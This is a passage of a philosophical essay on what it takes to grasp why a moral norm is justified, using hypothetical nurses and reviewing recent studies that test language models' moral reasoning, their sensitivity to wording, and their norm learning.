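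The task is still useful for finding out what a speaker thinks an act's wrongness depends on. If Colin says unwashed hands would be fine with the matron's permission, we learn that his judgment rests on authority or custom, but we can't tell from that alone whether his concept differs from Ruth's.

### Patients who judge but are not moved

Brain injuries provide a different kind of evidence because they can change a speaker who already had the concept. Some adults develop deficits in emotion and empathy after damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain. Doctors have called this condition "acquired sociopathy". In 2003 the philosopher Adina Roskies argued that these patients can still judge that an act is wrong but have lost the motivation that normally accompanies that judgment. If she is right, they are real examples of the amoralist.

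Their judgments do change somewhat. Miller and Cushman (2013) cite two studies in which such patients were more willing than other people to approve of directly harming someone for a greater good. The usual example is pushing a large man off a footbridge to stop a runaway train that would otherwise kill five people. In other studies, psychopaths and patients with frontotemporal dementia, a disease that damages the front and sides of the brain, gave similar answers. Feelings evidently influence which acts people condemn, but people who lose those feelings don't necessarily stop thinking about right and wrong, since these patients still weigh one death against five.

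If a patient says that lying to her sister is wrong, and means the same thing by it as she did before her injury, then having the concept can't require being motivated whenever one uses it. That favours the other two positions over a simple dispositional one. Someone who thinks convention is enough will say that she still speaks the same language and accepts correction from the same people, while someone who requires a grasp of justification will point out that she may remember exactly why lying would hurt her sister.

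A dispositionalist has two replies. One is that the injury blocks the patient's tendency to act without removing it, as exhaustion might for Ruth, though this is harder to believe if the damage is permanent. The better reply is that calling an act wrong in a doctor's office differs from deciding what one ought to do now, in the middle of a quarrel. Wedgwood's rule is about the second kind of thought. A patient who gives good answers about imaginary people may rarely conclude anything about what she herself ought to do, and in that case her failure to act is not evidence for or against his theory. To test it, researchers would have to observe her when she concludes that she ought to tell her sister the truth, and see whether she plans to do so.

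## What a test of grasp would have to change

On an ordinary shift, a student who walks in with unwashed hands breaks a written rule, disobeys the matron, annoys the other nurses and puts a patient at risk. Ruth and Colin both call this wrong, but nobody can tell from their verdicts which of these facts either is responding to. Turiel's question about authority separates only the matron's orders from the other facts, so a fuller test would separate each of the four in turn.

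A sensitivity test changes one feature of a case and checks whether the verdict changes as it should. The three positions suggest which features to change. If Colin only follows convention, his verdicts should change with what his colleagues and superiors do and say. If Ruth grasps the justification, hers should change with the risk to patients, so a tester can remove either the risk or the rule while keeping the other. McDowell's argument about outsiders suggests adding cases unlike any the nurses have judged. Dispositionalists don't need a separate test, since on their view a speaker's answers to changed cases are much of what it is to have the concept. A tester can also change only the wording, to detect a speaker whose verdicts depend on neither colleagues nor reasons.

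| What the tester changes | Case | Colin, who tracks convention | Ruth, who grasps the justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the rationale, keep the rule | Hands: the patient has gone home, and a nurse goes in unwashed to fetch a chair before the cleaners come. Colleagues still object. | Wrong | Against the rule, but not wrong |
| | Badge: new uniforms show the ward's name in large letters. Colleagues still insist on the left. | Wrong to wear it on the right | Against the rule, but hardly worth a reprimand |
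| Keep the rationale, remove the rule | Hands: the hospital withdraws the rule and colleagues stop objecting. Infections spread as before. | Not wrong to go in unwashed | Still wrong |
| | Badge: the hospital withdraws the rule and colleagues stop objecting. Patients still need to know who works there. | Not wrong to wear it on the right | Not wrong, if people can see it |
| Reverse the authority | Hands: the matron tells everyone to skip washing to save time, and they obey. | Not wrong to go in unwashed | Still wrong |
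| | Badge: the matron moves badges to the right, and everyone obeys. | The left is now wrong | The left is now wrong |
| Change the local convention | Hands: at another hospital, staff think it insulting to wash before seeing a patient. | Wrong to wash | Wrong not to wash, but do it out of sight |
| | Badge: at another hospital, staff wear badges on the right. | The left is wrong there | The left is wrong there |
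| Present a case the wording misses | Hands: a nurse washes, then uses a stethoscope that has just touched an infected patient. | Fine, since she washed | Wrong |
| | Badge: a plastic apron hides a badge on the left. | Fine, since it is on the left | She should move it |
| Change only the normative word | Hands: the tester asks if going in unwashed is "unacceptable" instead of "wrong". | Same answer as before | Same answer as before |
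| | Badge: the tester asks the same about wearing it on the right. | Same answer as before | Same answer as before |

A tester needs to ask about both the hands rule and the badges rule. A nurse who answered "still wrong" to everything, as Blair's psychopaths tended to, would agree with Ruth about hands after the matron reversed the rule. Her answer about badges would distinguish her from Ruth, who changes her mind about those as readily as Colin does.

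Ruth's answers also depend on details a tester has to control. If the matron were an expert on infection and cited new evidence that washing did no good, Ruth ought to listen, so the matron's reason must have nothing to do with infection. In the empty room, Ruth might say that nurses should wash anyway to keep up the habit. She would then be relying on another justification, and the tester would have to find a case where that one doesn't apply either.

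Swapping "wrong" for "unacceptable" can catch someone whose answers depend on how the question sounds, but it can't separate Ruth from Colin. A tester can learn more by using words that aren't synonyms. After the hospital withdraws the rule about hands, the tester could ask whether going in with unwashed hands is against the rules, and then whether it is wrong. Ruth will say no and then yes, while Colin will say no both times.

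### Queues, swimming pools and the purpose of a rule

Psychologists have run similar tests on adults. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, recruited 407 people online and analysed answers from the 301 left after attention checks. Each participant read about people who wanted to jump a queue at a deli, a bathroom or airport security, and said whether this was acceptable. In one case, a customer who has already bought soup drops his spoon on the floor and wants to jump the queue.

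Awad and colleagues expect most of us to let a deli customer skip the queue to fetch a new spoon or ask for a glass of tap water, but not to buy a soda, even if serving the soda takes no longer than pouring the water. The rule "wait your turn" seems to cover all three requests. The difference is probably that the queue exists to share out what the deli sells, which includes the soda but not the spoon or the water.

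The participants also estimated how long each person would hold up the queue, how much he stood to gain, and what would happen if people could always jump the queue for his reason. Awad and colleagues included the last question because they think people sometimes judge an act by imagining what would happen if everyone felt free to do it.

*When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) reports how participants in the United States judged exceptions to queuing and two other rules. Only 5 per cent would let someone go to the front because his flight left in three hours, but 88 per cent would let a diabetic who urgently needed sugar order first. In another story, only 3 per cent thought a man could break all his neighbour's windows for 100 dollars, but 87 per cent thought he could paint over a mural by the neighbour's daughter if a stranger would otherwise shoot his son.

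People could give these answers without knowing what queues or property are for, if they had learned that emergencies excuse almost anything. The case of the person who asks for a glass of water is a better test of whether they understand the rule, because it involves no emergency.

Jin and colleagues also invented a rule that participants could not have met before. A summer camp bans cannonballing, or jumping into the pool curled up in a ball, because the splashes would ruin the art beside it. One girl is too small to make a loud noise but still makes a big splash. About 32 per cent of participants would let her cannonball. In another version, the camp bans it because the noise distracts children in the art tent, and about 70 per cent would let a child jump in to escape a bee.

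These two cases differ both in the rule's purpose and in whether the child has an emergency, so comparing them doesn't show how much the purpose matters. A cleaner test would send the quiet girl to the camp that bans noise. If more people then let her jump, they would have to be responding to the rule's purpose, since the girl, her jump and the ban would be the same.

The invented rule is still a problem for the idea that people judge exceptions only by precedent, because nobody had seen an exception to it. A defender of this idea can answer that participants had seen exceptions to many other swimming pool rules.

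### What an explanation adds to a correct verdict

Two people can also give the same verdict for different reasons. Suppose two students both say it was wrong to use the dirty stethoscope, one because of the bacteria and the other because the patient might notice and complain.

In 2009 Alison Hills listed what people can normally do if they understand why an act is wrong. They can follow someone else's explanation and give one in their own words. They can conclude from the reason that the act is wrong, and supply the reason when they know only that the act is wrong. They can do the same for cases that are similar but not identical.

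Colin could follow a lecture on infection and recite the poster above the sink. He has more trouble getting from a fact about bacteria to a verdict that none of his colleagues has given.

A tester can use a student's explanation to predict what the student will say about other cases. If the first student objects to bacteria, she should still object when the patient is asleep, and stop objecting if the stethoscope has just been through a steriliser. If the second student is worried about complaints, he should stop worrying when the patient is asleep. In a related point about language models, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue in *Beyond Verdicts* that justifications are valuable only if the speaker would treat the same considerations as binding in similar cases. They surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral competence of language models. In 33 of these, researchers asked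 the models to justify their verdicts, but none investigated whether the verdicts rested on the justifications.

On contested questions, such as whether to hide a diagnosis from a dying man, a tester has no agreed answer to compare with the speaker's. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, propose judging how well a model can defend whatever answer it gives. They identify the kind of argument it used and ask the critical questions that the philosopher Douglas Walton and his co-authors attached to that kind. They then score the replies on whether the claims are reasonable to believe, bear on the conclusion and give enough reason for it. Ruth, who argues from consequences, would have to say how likely an infection is, and Colin, who cites a rule, would have to say whether this case might be an exception.

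A good barrister would do well under such questioning even if she thought her client was guilty, so the score doesn't show what produced the verdict. Henselmans and colleagues partly address this problem by separately examining the reasoning a model writes before its verdict and the justification it gives afterwards. But the judges that score the replies are also language models. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) likens using one model to judge another's moral sensitivity to having students mark each other's homework.

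Paulina Sliwa argues in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* that Hills's list is too narrow, partly because it can't account for the importance of first-hand experience. A nurse who has nearly died of an infection she caught in hospital may understand the wrong of treating patients with dirty hands better than before, although she could always explain it. *The Object of Moral Understanding* (2024) raises another objection to Hills, that someone can work back from an act's wrongness to what makes it wrong and still not grasp how this bears on what to do. A tester should therefore also ask what the speaker would do next.

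A tester who insisted on explanations would also fail Walter, the porter who can't say why he stops teasing a frightened patient. I would count a good explanation as evidence that someone grasps a reason, but if their verdicts change in the right cases, I would not treat a bad explanation as proof that they don't grasp it.

### The facsimile problem

Suppose Colin had memorized a transcript of every conversation Ruth had ever had about nursing. He could repeat her verdict and explanation for any question she had already been asked. Language models are trained on a vast number of such conversations. Haas and colleagues, including Joshua May, call the resulting difficulty the facsimile problem in their 2026 roadmap in *Nature*. Researchers can't easily tell whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data, as Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026)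 describe the difficulty in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*.

The roadmap's distinction between moral performance and moral competence starts from Noam Chomsky's distinction in language. Competence is a speaker's knowledge of her language, and performance is her use of it on particular occasions. We often infer what people know from what they do. If a child keeps producing new grammatical sentences, she probably knows some grammar. Freire and colleagues argue that this inference is unsafe for language models, because a model could produce good moral answers without the understanding or concern that normally leads a person to give them.

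Haas and colleagues therefore recommend adversarial tests, designed to expose a facsimile if there is one. According to UAB Reporter, the questions have to be new, because models have already been trained on the tests that psychologists wrote for people and on commentary about the answers. One of the roadmap's examples involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother.

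The roadmap also describes the challenge of "moral multidimensionality". Moral judgments depend on many considerations, and a speaker has to tell which are relevant. Lying to your wife is usually fine if it keeps her surprise party secret, but the day of the week makes no difference to whether a lie is wrong. A test should change both relevant and irrelevant details. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* uses irrelevant changes, like the day of the week, and checks whether a model still picks out the same moral features.

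The two accounts of the roadmap describe the remaining challenge, pluralism, differently. UAB Reporter presents it as the variation in moral norms between domains and cultures, which may call for a global effort to develop tests for particular cultures. Freire and colleagues worry that a single model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and may have no stable standpoint.

Both problems affect the tests in the table. A tester from another culture may be mistaken about what a rule is for, as Shweder may have been about the son who ate chicken after his father's death. And if a model answers like Ruth in one conversation and like Colin in the next, running a test once provides very little evidence. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes the facsimile problem as the possibility that a model imitates moral reasoning but has no stable commitments.

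Few existing evaluations are designed to address these difficulties. Snoswell and colleagues found that 66 of the 69 papers they reviewed used fixed sets of cases, which newer models may have encountered in training. In 52 papers, researchers compared the models' judgments with a reference standard, such as the answers of paid online workers. *Position* (2026) similarly argues that most benchmarks check whether models reproduce human values, and few check whether they can apply a moral principle correctly to a particular case. Ruth and Colin agree with ordinary people about ordinary cases, so a benchmark that checks whether they reproduce human values couldn't distinguish them.

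Snoswell and colleagues object most strongly to prepackaged cases, in which the experimenter has already picked out the facts that matter. They compare this to doing 99 per cent of the work for the model and then grading it on the last 1 per cent. The table has the same weakness, because anyone who reads that a stethoscope has just touched an infected patient can guess that the stethoscope is the problem. A harder test would show Colin an hour of film from the ward and ask whether anyone had done anything wrong.

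### How much a pass is worth

Passing a test is weak evidence that a speaker grasps why a norm is justified if an imitator would probably have passed too. Imagine 200 speakers, of whom 100 grasp the justification and 100 only imitate people who do. Before the test, a speaker chosen at random has a 50 per cent chance of grasping it.

Suppose half the speakers tested grasp the justification and half are imitators. If 90 of the first group and 70 of the imitators pass an easy test, a pass raises the chance that a speaker grasps the justification from 50 per cent to only about 56 per cent (90 in 160). If 90 of the first group still pass a harder test but only 20 of the imitators do, a pass raises that chance to about 82 per cent (90 in 110).

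Repeating the easy test provides less evidence than independent tests would, because an imitator who has learned to pass one version will probably pass the others. If the results were independent, three passes would raise the chance that the speaker grasps the reasons to about 68 per cent.

Nobody knows the real figures for the tests in the table. The figure for imitators is especially hard to estimate, because it depends on what they have had the chance to imitate. If Colin's training had included the table, he could give all of Ruth's answers without knowing any more about infection than before.

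Someone who grasps a norm's justification can still fail the test. At the end of a night shift, Ruth may say the stethoscope is fine because she hasn't taken in the question. In the invented example, 10 of the 40 speakers who fail the easy test grasp the justification. The way a tester asks can also hide an ability. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reports that even some smaller models reason well about moral cases when researchers elicit their answers better.

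### Whether the tests only reveal finer conventions

A defender of convention can accept every answer in the table and still hold that Ruth only knows the conventions better than Colin does. On this view, English speakers follow a subtle practice: they keep condemning dangerous acts after the boss permits them, but stop caring about badges when the custom changes. Ruth has learned this practice, and Colin has learned a cruder version in which speakers call an act wrong whenever the people around them condemn it.

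He is right that Ruth learned from other people which facts to hold against an act. But on Lewis's account, people follow a convention because others do, and would rather switch to a different one if nearly everyone else did. So the tester can also change the subtler practice. Suppose that nurses everywhere, including the ones who trained Ruth, stopped counting infection as a reason against anything, although patients kept dying of it. If Ruth then lost interest in unwashed hands, the defender would be right about her. If she kept objecting to them, she would not be objecting because others did.

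The defender might reply that Ruth is now following a deeper convention of calling an act wrong when there is good reason against it, whatever anybody says. But nobody can follow that convention without responding to reasons, so he would still be using the word "convention" while accepting what his opponents say about Ruth.

He could also add a new clause to his convention each time Ruth gives an answer that the old version doesn't explain. Before choosing the next case, the tester can prevent this by asking him to write the convention down. A list of things that nurses condemn won't cover equipment that nobody has used yet. He could cover it by writing "whatever might infect a patient", but that is Ruth's reason.

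This answer works better in principle than in practice. No experimenter can change what nurses everywhere think, and Ruth may be wrong about what she would do if they thought differently. Her success also wouldn't show that Colin lacks the concept of wrongness, since he might have borrowed it from other speakers, as Burge's patient borrowed the concept of arthritis.

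## Whether language models respond to reasons or to wording

A language model might change its verdict because a tester said "unacceptable" instead of "wrong", which neither Ruth nor Colin would do. It learned from text which words tend to go together, so its answer could depend on a "must" in the question rather than on what happened to a patient. A model that answered this way would understand less than Colin, who at least responds to what his colleagues approve and condemn.

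### Adding the word "must"

Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, looked for this weakness using sentences about everyday acts, such as "I play with the boy's cars", and about people's roles, such as a waitress who politely takes customers' orders. They compared each sentence with a version containing a word of obligation, as in "I must play with the boy's cars." They tested seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o as of May 2025, and showed some of the pairs to 100 people. The table gives the average scores for obligation, out of 5.

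| Sentences about | People, without "must" | People, with "must" | GPT-4o, without an obligation word | GPT-4o, with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday acts | 1.90 | 3.33 | 0.10 | 4.90 |
| People's roles | 3.11 | 4.17 | 0.30 | 4.95 |

GPT-4o's scores seem to depend almost entirely on the word. People reacted to the word too, but they saw some obligation in the waitress's job even when the word was missing, and they gave acts like playing with toy cars only a middling score when it was used.

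The comparison is weaker than it appears in the table. People answered the question "Does the context of the sentence imply an obligation?" on a scale from 1 to 5, so they could choose 3 for a weak obligation but could not give a 0. In the main experiments, the models could answer only 1 or 0 when asked whether a sentence was "deontic", meaning that it concerns obligation or permission. GPT-4o's four scores are exactly five times the proportions of sentences that it called deontic in that test, so they are probably yes-or-no answers converted to a larger scale.

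Wording can also be the right basis for judging whether a sentence is deontic. "I must play with the boy's cars" concerns an obligation because of the word "must", just as "Shut the door" is a command whether or not anyone should shut the door. A linguist who knew nothing about the boy could give the same answer as GPT-4o. When the everyday sentences contained a negated form such as "must not", GPT-4o called 98 per cent of them deontic. Park and colleagues count this as the same effect, but a prohibition is also deontic.

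The results were different when Park and colleagues also asked whether each sentence "mandates compliance in all cases". GPT-4o answered no to nearly all the everyday sentences, with or without "must", although some other models still answered yes more often when the word was there. So "must" did not control GPT-4o's answers to every question about obligation. But GPT-4o was not necessarily weighing reasons, because "in all cases" is so demanding that a speaker could answer no to almost anything.

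Another experiment tested the models on 110 stories in which something prevents a person from meeting an obligation. In one, a volunteer has promised to help at a food bank on Saturday, but a family emergency calls her out of town that morning. Adding "must" to the stories made little difference to the models' answers about whether the person still had to meet the obligation, and the small differences were not all in the same direction.

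Park and colleagues also reduced the effect of obligation words by giving the models four labelled examples and asking them to reason first. On average, the six models had labelled 88 per cent of everyday sentences containing an obligation word as obligations, and this fell to 28 per cent. One of the examples was "Employees have to relax and watch a movie tonight!", which the researchers had labelled as not an obligation. The models may have reasoned better, or they may just have learned which sense of "obligation" the researchers meant. Asking for reasons without examples helped less, since a model might explain that a sentence was an obligation because it included the word "must".

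Even a careful reader should give "must" some weight. If a new colleague tells Ruth, "I must check this patient every ten minutes," Ruth will assume that there is a reason. But models also react to changes that don't suggest a reason. Kilov and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which Albrecht and two co-authors reversed models' ethical verdicts by rewording cases without changing their moral content. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* cites a 2026 study in which Shaw and colleagues used irrelevant emotional context to shift models' moral judgments by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases. These results are better evidence of a failure to respond to reasons than GPT-4o's reaction to "must".

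How often a model uses words like "should" doesn't show whether it grasps obligation. *The Deontic Gap* (Hart, Allred and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, compared writing by people and by models in several genres, including stories and answers to questions. The models used "should" and "have to" less often than people did, but used "need to" in instructions at least as often. Hart and colleagues attribute this to the formal prose in the models' training data. A nurse who writes "Wash your hands before entering" gives the same instruction as one who writes "You should wash your hands", so counting uses of "should" would measure their style.

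### Reasoning from "must" to "may"

Colin may have mastered the logic of "wrong" without seeing any authority in the norms he cites. In *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) tested whether five models had mastered the logic of obligation. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, as "It is permitted to answer the question" follows from "It is obligatory to answer the question."

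Without worked examples, GPT-4o got 84 per cent of these normative problems right, compared with 94 per cent of similar problems about what is certain or possible. The difference may have little to do with norms, because the normative set included three disputed patterns that had no counterpart in the other set. One goes from "You must tell the truth" to "You must tell the truth or lie", which standard deontic logic allows but most people find odd. The models tended to accept this inference, and Ozeki and colleagues counted that as a mistake. With one worked example of each pattern, GPT-4o got 97 per cent of the normative problems right and 92 per cent of the others.

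Most of the models also had trouble inferring permission from obligation, although they accepted the logically equivalent inference from "not permitted" to "not obligatory". Ozeki and colleagues attributed much of this inconsistency to how they had worded permission. GPT-4o denied that "You can choose to take care of your health" follows from "You must take care of your health", because "can choose to" makes it sound optional. Most English speakers would probably agree with GPT-4o. Its sensitivity to wording helped it understand the sentence, although its answer was marked wrong.

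Ozeki and colleagues also varied what the sentences were about. GPT-4o got 94 per cent of the normative problems right when they fitted common sense and 87 per cent when they contained invented words, as in "It is not obligatory to flibbertigibbet." Its score fell to 72 per cent when they contradicted common sense, as in "It is not obligatory to care for your children." A model that responded only to the pattern of "obligatory" and "permitted" would do equally well on all three kinds of problem. GPT-4o's answers seem to depend partly on which norms people really have, and this led to more errors when a problem required it to assume different ones.

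GPT-4o did worse at reasoning from norms that conflict with those in its training data. People make similar mistakes, but the result counts against the kind of understanding that lets someone reason from a norm without accepting it. Raz's dinner guest, for example, can work out what follows from his friend's vegetarianism while rejecting it himself. The finding does not extend to every model, since Microsoft's Phi-4 did best on the problems that contradicted common sense.

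### Finding the facts that matter

Kilov and colleagues examined whether prepackaged cases make models look better than they are. They first gave six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, twelve stories from published research. The models and a group of lay people had to list the morally relevant features of each story, divide 100 points among them by importance, explain why each feature mattered, reach a conclusion and name any further information they would want. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs and chose the better one for each task.

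No model did worse than the lay people on any task. Four of the six models did better at identifying the relevant features, and GPT-4o did better on four of the five tasks.

For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues used twelve new stories that had no morally loaded language and mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. Such a story about Ruth's ward might mention the rain, the broken lift, a nurse's holiday plans and, in passing, that the nurse had borrowed her stethoscope from the isolation room. This time 586 people compared the answers, which now included some by professional philosophers.

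Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did worse than the lay people at identifying what mattered, and Claude and Gemini also did worse at weighing it. The other three models did about as well as the lay people on both tasks. None of the six differed from the lay people in giving reasons or drawing conclusions, and Gemini did better than they did at naming missing information.

The differences were modest. Kilov and colleagues used a statistical method, similar to chess ratings, that estimates how often one contestant would beat another. Their estimates imply that people would prefer Claude's list of relevant features to the lay person's about 41% of the time, and DeepSeek's about 47%. The researchers had picked the best human answer to each story, so the models were competing with better-than-typical lay answers. The philosophers did no better than the lay people, either because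 this selection had made the lay answers so strong or because the judges did not value what philosophers do well.

The second set of stories also differed from the first in two ways. The relevant facts were harder to spot, and the stories could not have appeared in the models' training data. A model might do worse on unfamiliar stories even if the relevant facts were easy to spot. Testing this would require new stories that present only the relevant facts.

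Even so, the results fit a speaker who often fails to notice a relevant fact but can explain why it matters once somebody points it out. Colin might miss the borrowed stethoscope in the same way.

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, from June 2026, takes a more favourable view of models, though Seth Lazar co-wrote both papers. It re-examines MoReBench, a collection of moral dilemmas for which philosophers listed the points a good analysis should cover. The new study asked models to write such lists themselves. On 100 dilemmas, the lists by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered between 84 and 89 per cent of the philosophers' points, by weight, compared with between 68 and 72 per cent for the same models' ordinary analyses.

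So a model can leave a consideration out of its answer even when it is able to think of it. But a writer asked for a list has reason to include everything that might matter. In a subset of 100 dilemmas, points found only in the models' lists outnumbered points found only in the philosophers' lists by more than two to one. Some of those extra points may be good, but mentioning the rain, the lift and the stethoscope does not show that a speaker knows which of them puts the patient at risk.

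The study's other main finding is that 44 per cent of the philosophers' criteria were too specific by the benchmark's own rules. Rewriting them raised the average score of 13 models from 71 to 89 per cent. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, then scored almost the same as GPT-5.4, which is one of the strongest models and had proposed the rewrites. The original criteria may have been unfair to the models, but a test that hardly separates these two is weak evidence of which understands more.

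The two papers conflict over whether models are good at identifying morally relevant facts. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* claims that they are good at this, and it lists the work of Kilov and colleagues among the sceptical studies it criticises as overstated. But its evidence comes from dilemmas whose writers had already selected the facts. It does not reanalyse the stories with buried facts, and it concedes that a model may still fail where it "must discern what matters for itself". Kilov and colleagues also found that models did well when someone had selected the facts for them, so the papers largely agree about carefully prepared cases.

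The two papers also test different generations of models. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 may be better than GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at finding a buried fact, but neither paper tests the newer models on the stories that would show whether they are.

### Learning a norm from other speakers

Even if models don't reliably respond to reasons, they might still follow conventions well. Colin learned to wear his badge on the left by watching whom his colleagues told off. One of them hums on her rounds, but he hasn't copied her because nobody minds whether he hums.

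Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, tested whether models could learn norms in this way. They invented 48 arbitrary norms unlikely to have appeared in the models' training data, such as writing "brimble" in place of "because". A small Gemma model joined two other models that already followed one of these norms, and the group discussed difficult exam questions. If the newcomer followed the norm, the others shared their reasoning, which helped it answer correctly. Otherwise, they replied "No response."

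Although the newcomer had a record of the last ten discussions, it rarely followed the norm and answered less than 30 per cent of the questions correctly. Using a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet, did not solve the problem. Wynn and colleagues then added a separate step in which a model studied the group's messages and edited the newcomer's draft to fit. Some versions of this step also examined which messages the group had rejected. With the added step, the newcomer followed the norm much more often, though its success varied widely with the kind of norm and the model doing the editing.

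Next, the researchers gave the established members personal habits that nobody enforced. In one group, the norm was to include a particular symbol, but members also happened to use a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish". One model recorded the group's norm as requiring all four in every message. In general, models that followed the norm better also copied the habits more, and many models copied the habits more often than they followed the norm. The versions that examined rejected messages did somewhat better but still copied habits.

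Leibo and colleagues define norms by sanctions, so on their theory these models failed to identify which of the members' behaviours the group enforced. Colin can do that, so the models' failure goes beyond not considering what the norm was for.

Copying everything sometimes makes sense. A newcomer who copies the triangle and "velmish" along with the required symbol gets into the discussion. To find out which of them mattered, the newcomer would have to leave one out and risk exclusion. Children also copy adults' pointless actions, apparently because they take those actions to be norms. But Wynn and colleagues cite research in which preschoolers copied fewer pointless actions when copying had a downside.

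To give the models a similar reason to be selective, Wynn and colleagues limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words and gave the other members time-consuming habits, such as writing a sonnet before answering. A newcomer who understood that the sonnet was optional would skip it. Instead, the newcomers followed the norm less often and got more questions wrong. When Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model at following norms, did the editing, norm-following and exam scores both fell by more than half. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models kept copying the habits even when it hurt their performance. This is the most likely explanation, but the word limit might also have made the exam questions harder, so the lower scores are less direct evidence of copying than a count of sonnets would be.

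These results concern norms that a model has to pick up from a few conversations. They don't show that a model is bad at applying "wrong" as English speakers do, which it has learned from an enormous amount of text. A model might know what most people condemn and still be slow to learn what a new group condemns. Failing to track a new convention also doesn't suggest that a model relies on reasons instead, because it might track neither conventions nor reasons.

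### Tracing a verdict inside a model

Researchers can also look inside a model for the parts that produce its verdicts. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) did this in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* with 14 openly available models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. All were fairly small, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

The researchers wrote pairs of phrases that differ in only a few words. One moral pair is "Comforting a crying child at the playground" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground". An etiquette pair is about greeting or avoiding the host at a party, and a prudential pair is about inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip. Other pairs concern how well someone makes something or reasons from evidence, and control pairs describe good and bad things without judging anyone's conduct. Five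 people rated the pairs without knowing their categories, and the researchers kept the 227 on which the raters largely agreed with them. They then added "is morally" or just "is" to each phrase and measured how much more likely the model was to produce words such as "good" and "right" next than words such as "bad" and "wrong".

The researchers used activation patching to find the parts responsible. A language model contains many components called attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. The researchers ran the model on the sentence about comforting the child and recorded each head's output. They then ran it on the sentence about mocking the child once for each head, replacing that head's output with the one recorded from the comforting sentence. If the verdict on mocking became more favourable, that head carried some of the information on which the verdict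 depends.

In each model, Liga and colleagues had picked out ten heads that strongly affected verdicts on an earlier set of moral sentences. If these heads were specific to morality, they should have mattered more for the new moral pairs than for the pairs about manners, prudence and so on. With "morally" in the sentence, they accounted for the same share of the total effect in both groups, a ratio of 1.00. Without it, their share was slightly smaller for the moral pairs, a ratio of 0.90. Removing the ten heads' output shrank the model's preference for the better act by a fifth to a quarter, whether the pair was moral or not.

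These models therefore use much the same internal processes to judge mocking a child and snubbing a host. That doesn't show that they fail to grasp the difference. A nurse uses the same arithmetic to work out a dose and to split a restaurant bill, but she knows that a mistake in the dose could kill someone. Ruth and Colin might also use the same part of the brain to reach the verdict "wrong", but reach it because of different facts.

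Psychologists disagree about whether people have separate machinery for moral judgment. Turiel treats morality as a domain of its own, while Haidt and others treat moral judgment as one use of a general capacity to evaluate. If Haidt is right, Ruth uses the same capacity to judge hands and badges, but that wouldn't imply that she can't see why infection matters. Separate machinery wouldn't prove that a model grasped anything either, because attention heads that dealt only with moral cases might just store what people condemn.

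The study's results on wording are mixed. Liga and colleagues also examined "features", patterns that a second program extracts from a model's internal state to describe it in simpler terms. They found features that separated moral sentences from neutral ones, then swapped the sentences' last words. In one small Llama model, these features mostly detected the word "morally". Their average activity on moral sentences fell from 0.150 to 0.007 when "typically" replaced "morally", and on neutral sentences it rose from 0.001 to 0.096 when the sentences ended in "morally".

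But the models' verdicts did not depend on the word "morally". Without it, each model still clearly favoured the better act in at least 57 of the 80 moral pairs, and this still depended on the ten heads. The features also captured very little of the difference between phrases like the ones about comforting and mocking, so they may reflect the limits of the tool more than how a model reaches its verdict.

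The models also had information about which standard applied. The researchers gave them five example sentences, then asked them to complete phrases such as "Mocking a crying child at the playground is a matter of". The most probable of the five possible standards matched the human raters' choice 81 to 92 per cent of the time, depending on the model. The researchers then interfered with the information about the standard in eight of the models. In seven of these, the preference for the better act in moral pairs weakened by 2 to 11 per cent. The information therefore has a small influence on moral verdicts.

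A model that responded only to the word "morally" could not do this, but Colin could. He has heard people call dirty hands a moral matter and the side of a badge a matter of custom, and he can repeat the classification without knowing what justifies either rule.

### Asking a model about permission

Turiel's test would show more, because it reveals what a verdict depends on. Liga and colleagues cite his moral/conventional distinction and contrast moral pairs with etiquette pairs, but they don't ask whether the act would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it. A tester could turn their examples into such a test by adding that the host had asked guests not to greet her, and that a teacher had said pupils could mock anyone who cried. Most four-year-olds would probably excuse the guests and still condemn the mockery.

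A model that gave the same answers would pass, but the facsimile problem makes it better to test with norms that nobody has written about.

The hidden-norms experiment suggests a way to test this. Suppose the group requires members to include "velmish" in every message and to mark any claim they haven't checked, because unchecked claims have misled them before. Once the newcomer has learned both norms, a senior member announces that nobody needs to follow either. If the newcomer keeps following both, it is probably just copying what it has seen. If it drops both, it is following authority. If it drops "velmish" but keeps marking unchecked claims, it is behaving as Ruth would, unless its developer had already trained it to mark them.

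## Models that repeat their developers' standards

Developers teach their models some norms directly. They write down how a model should behave, train it to behave that way, and often train it to explain itself too. If someone asks such a model for help forging a prescription, it may refuse and add that forged prescriptions can kill people. Ruth would say much the same, but Colin could have read it off a poster. The model's developer wrote the explanation the model learned and decided how often the model would see it in training.

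### How a specification enters training

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its specification a constitution and teaches it to new models through documents, example conversations and reinforcement learning.

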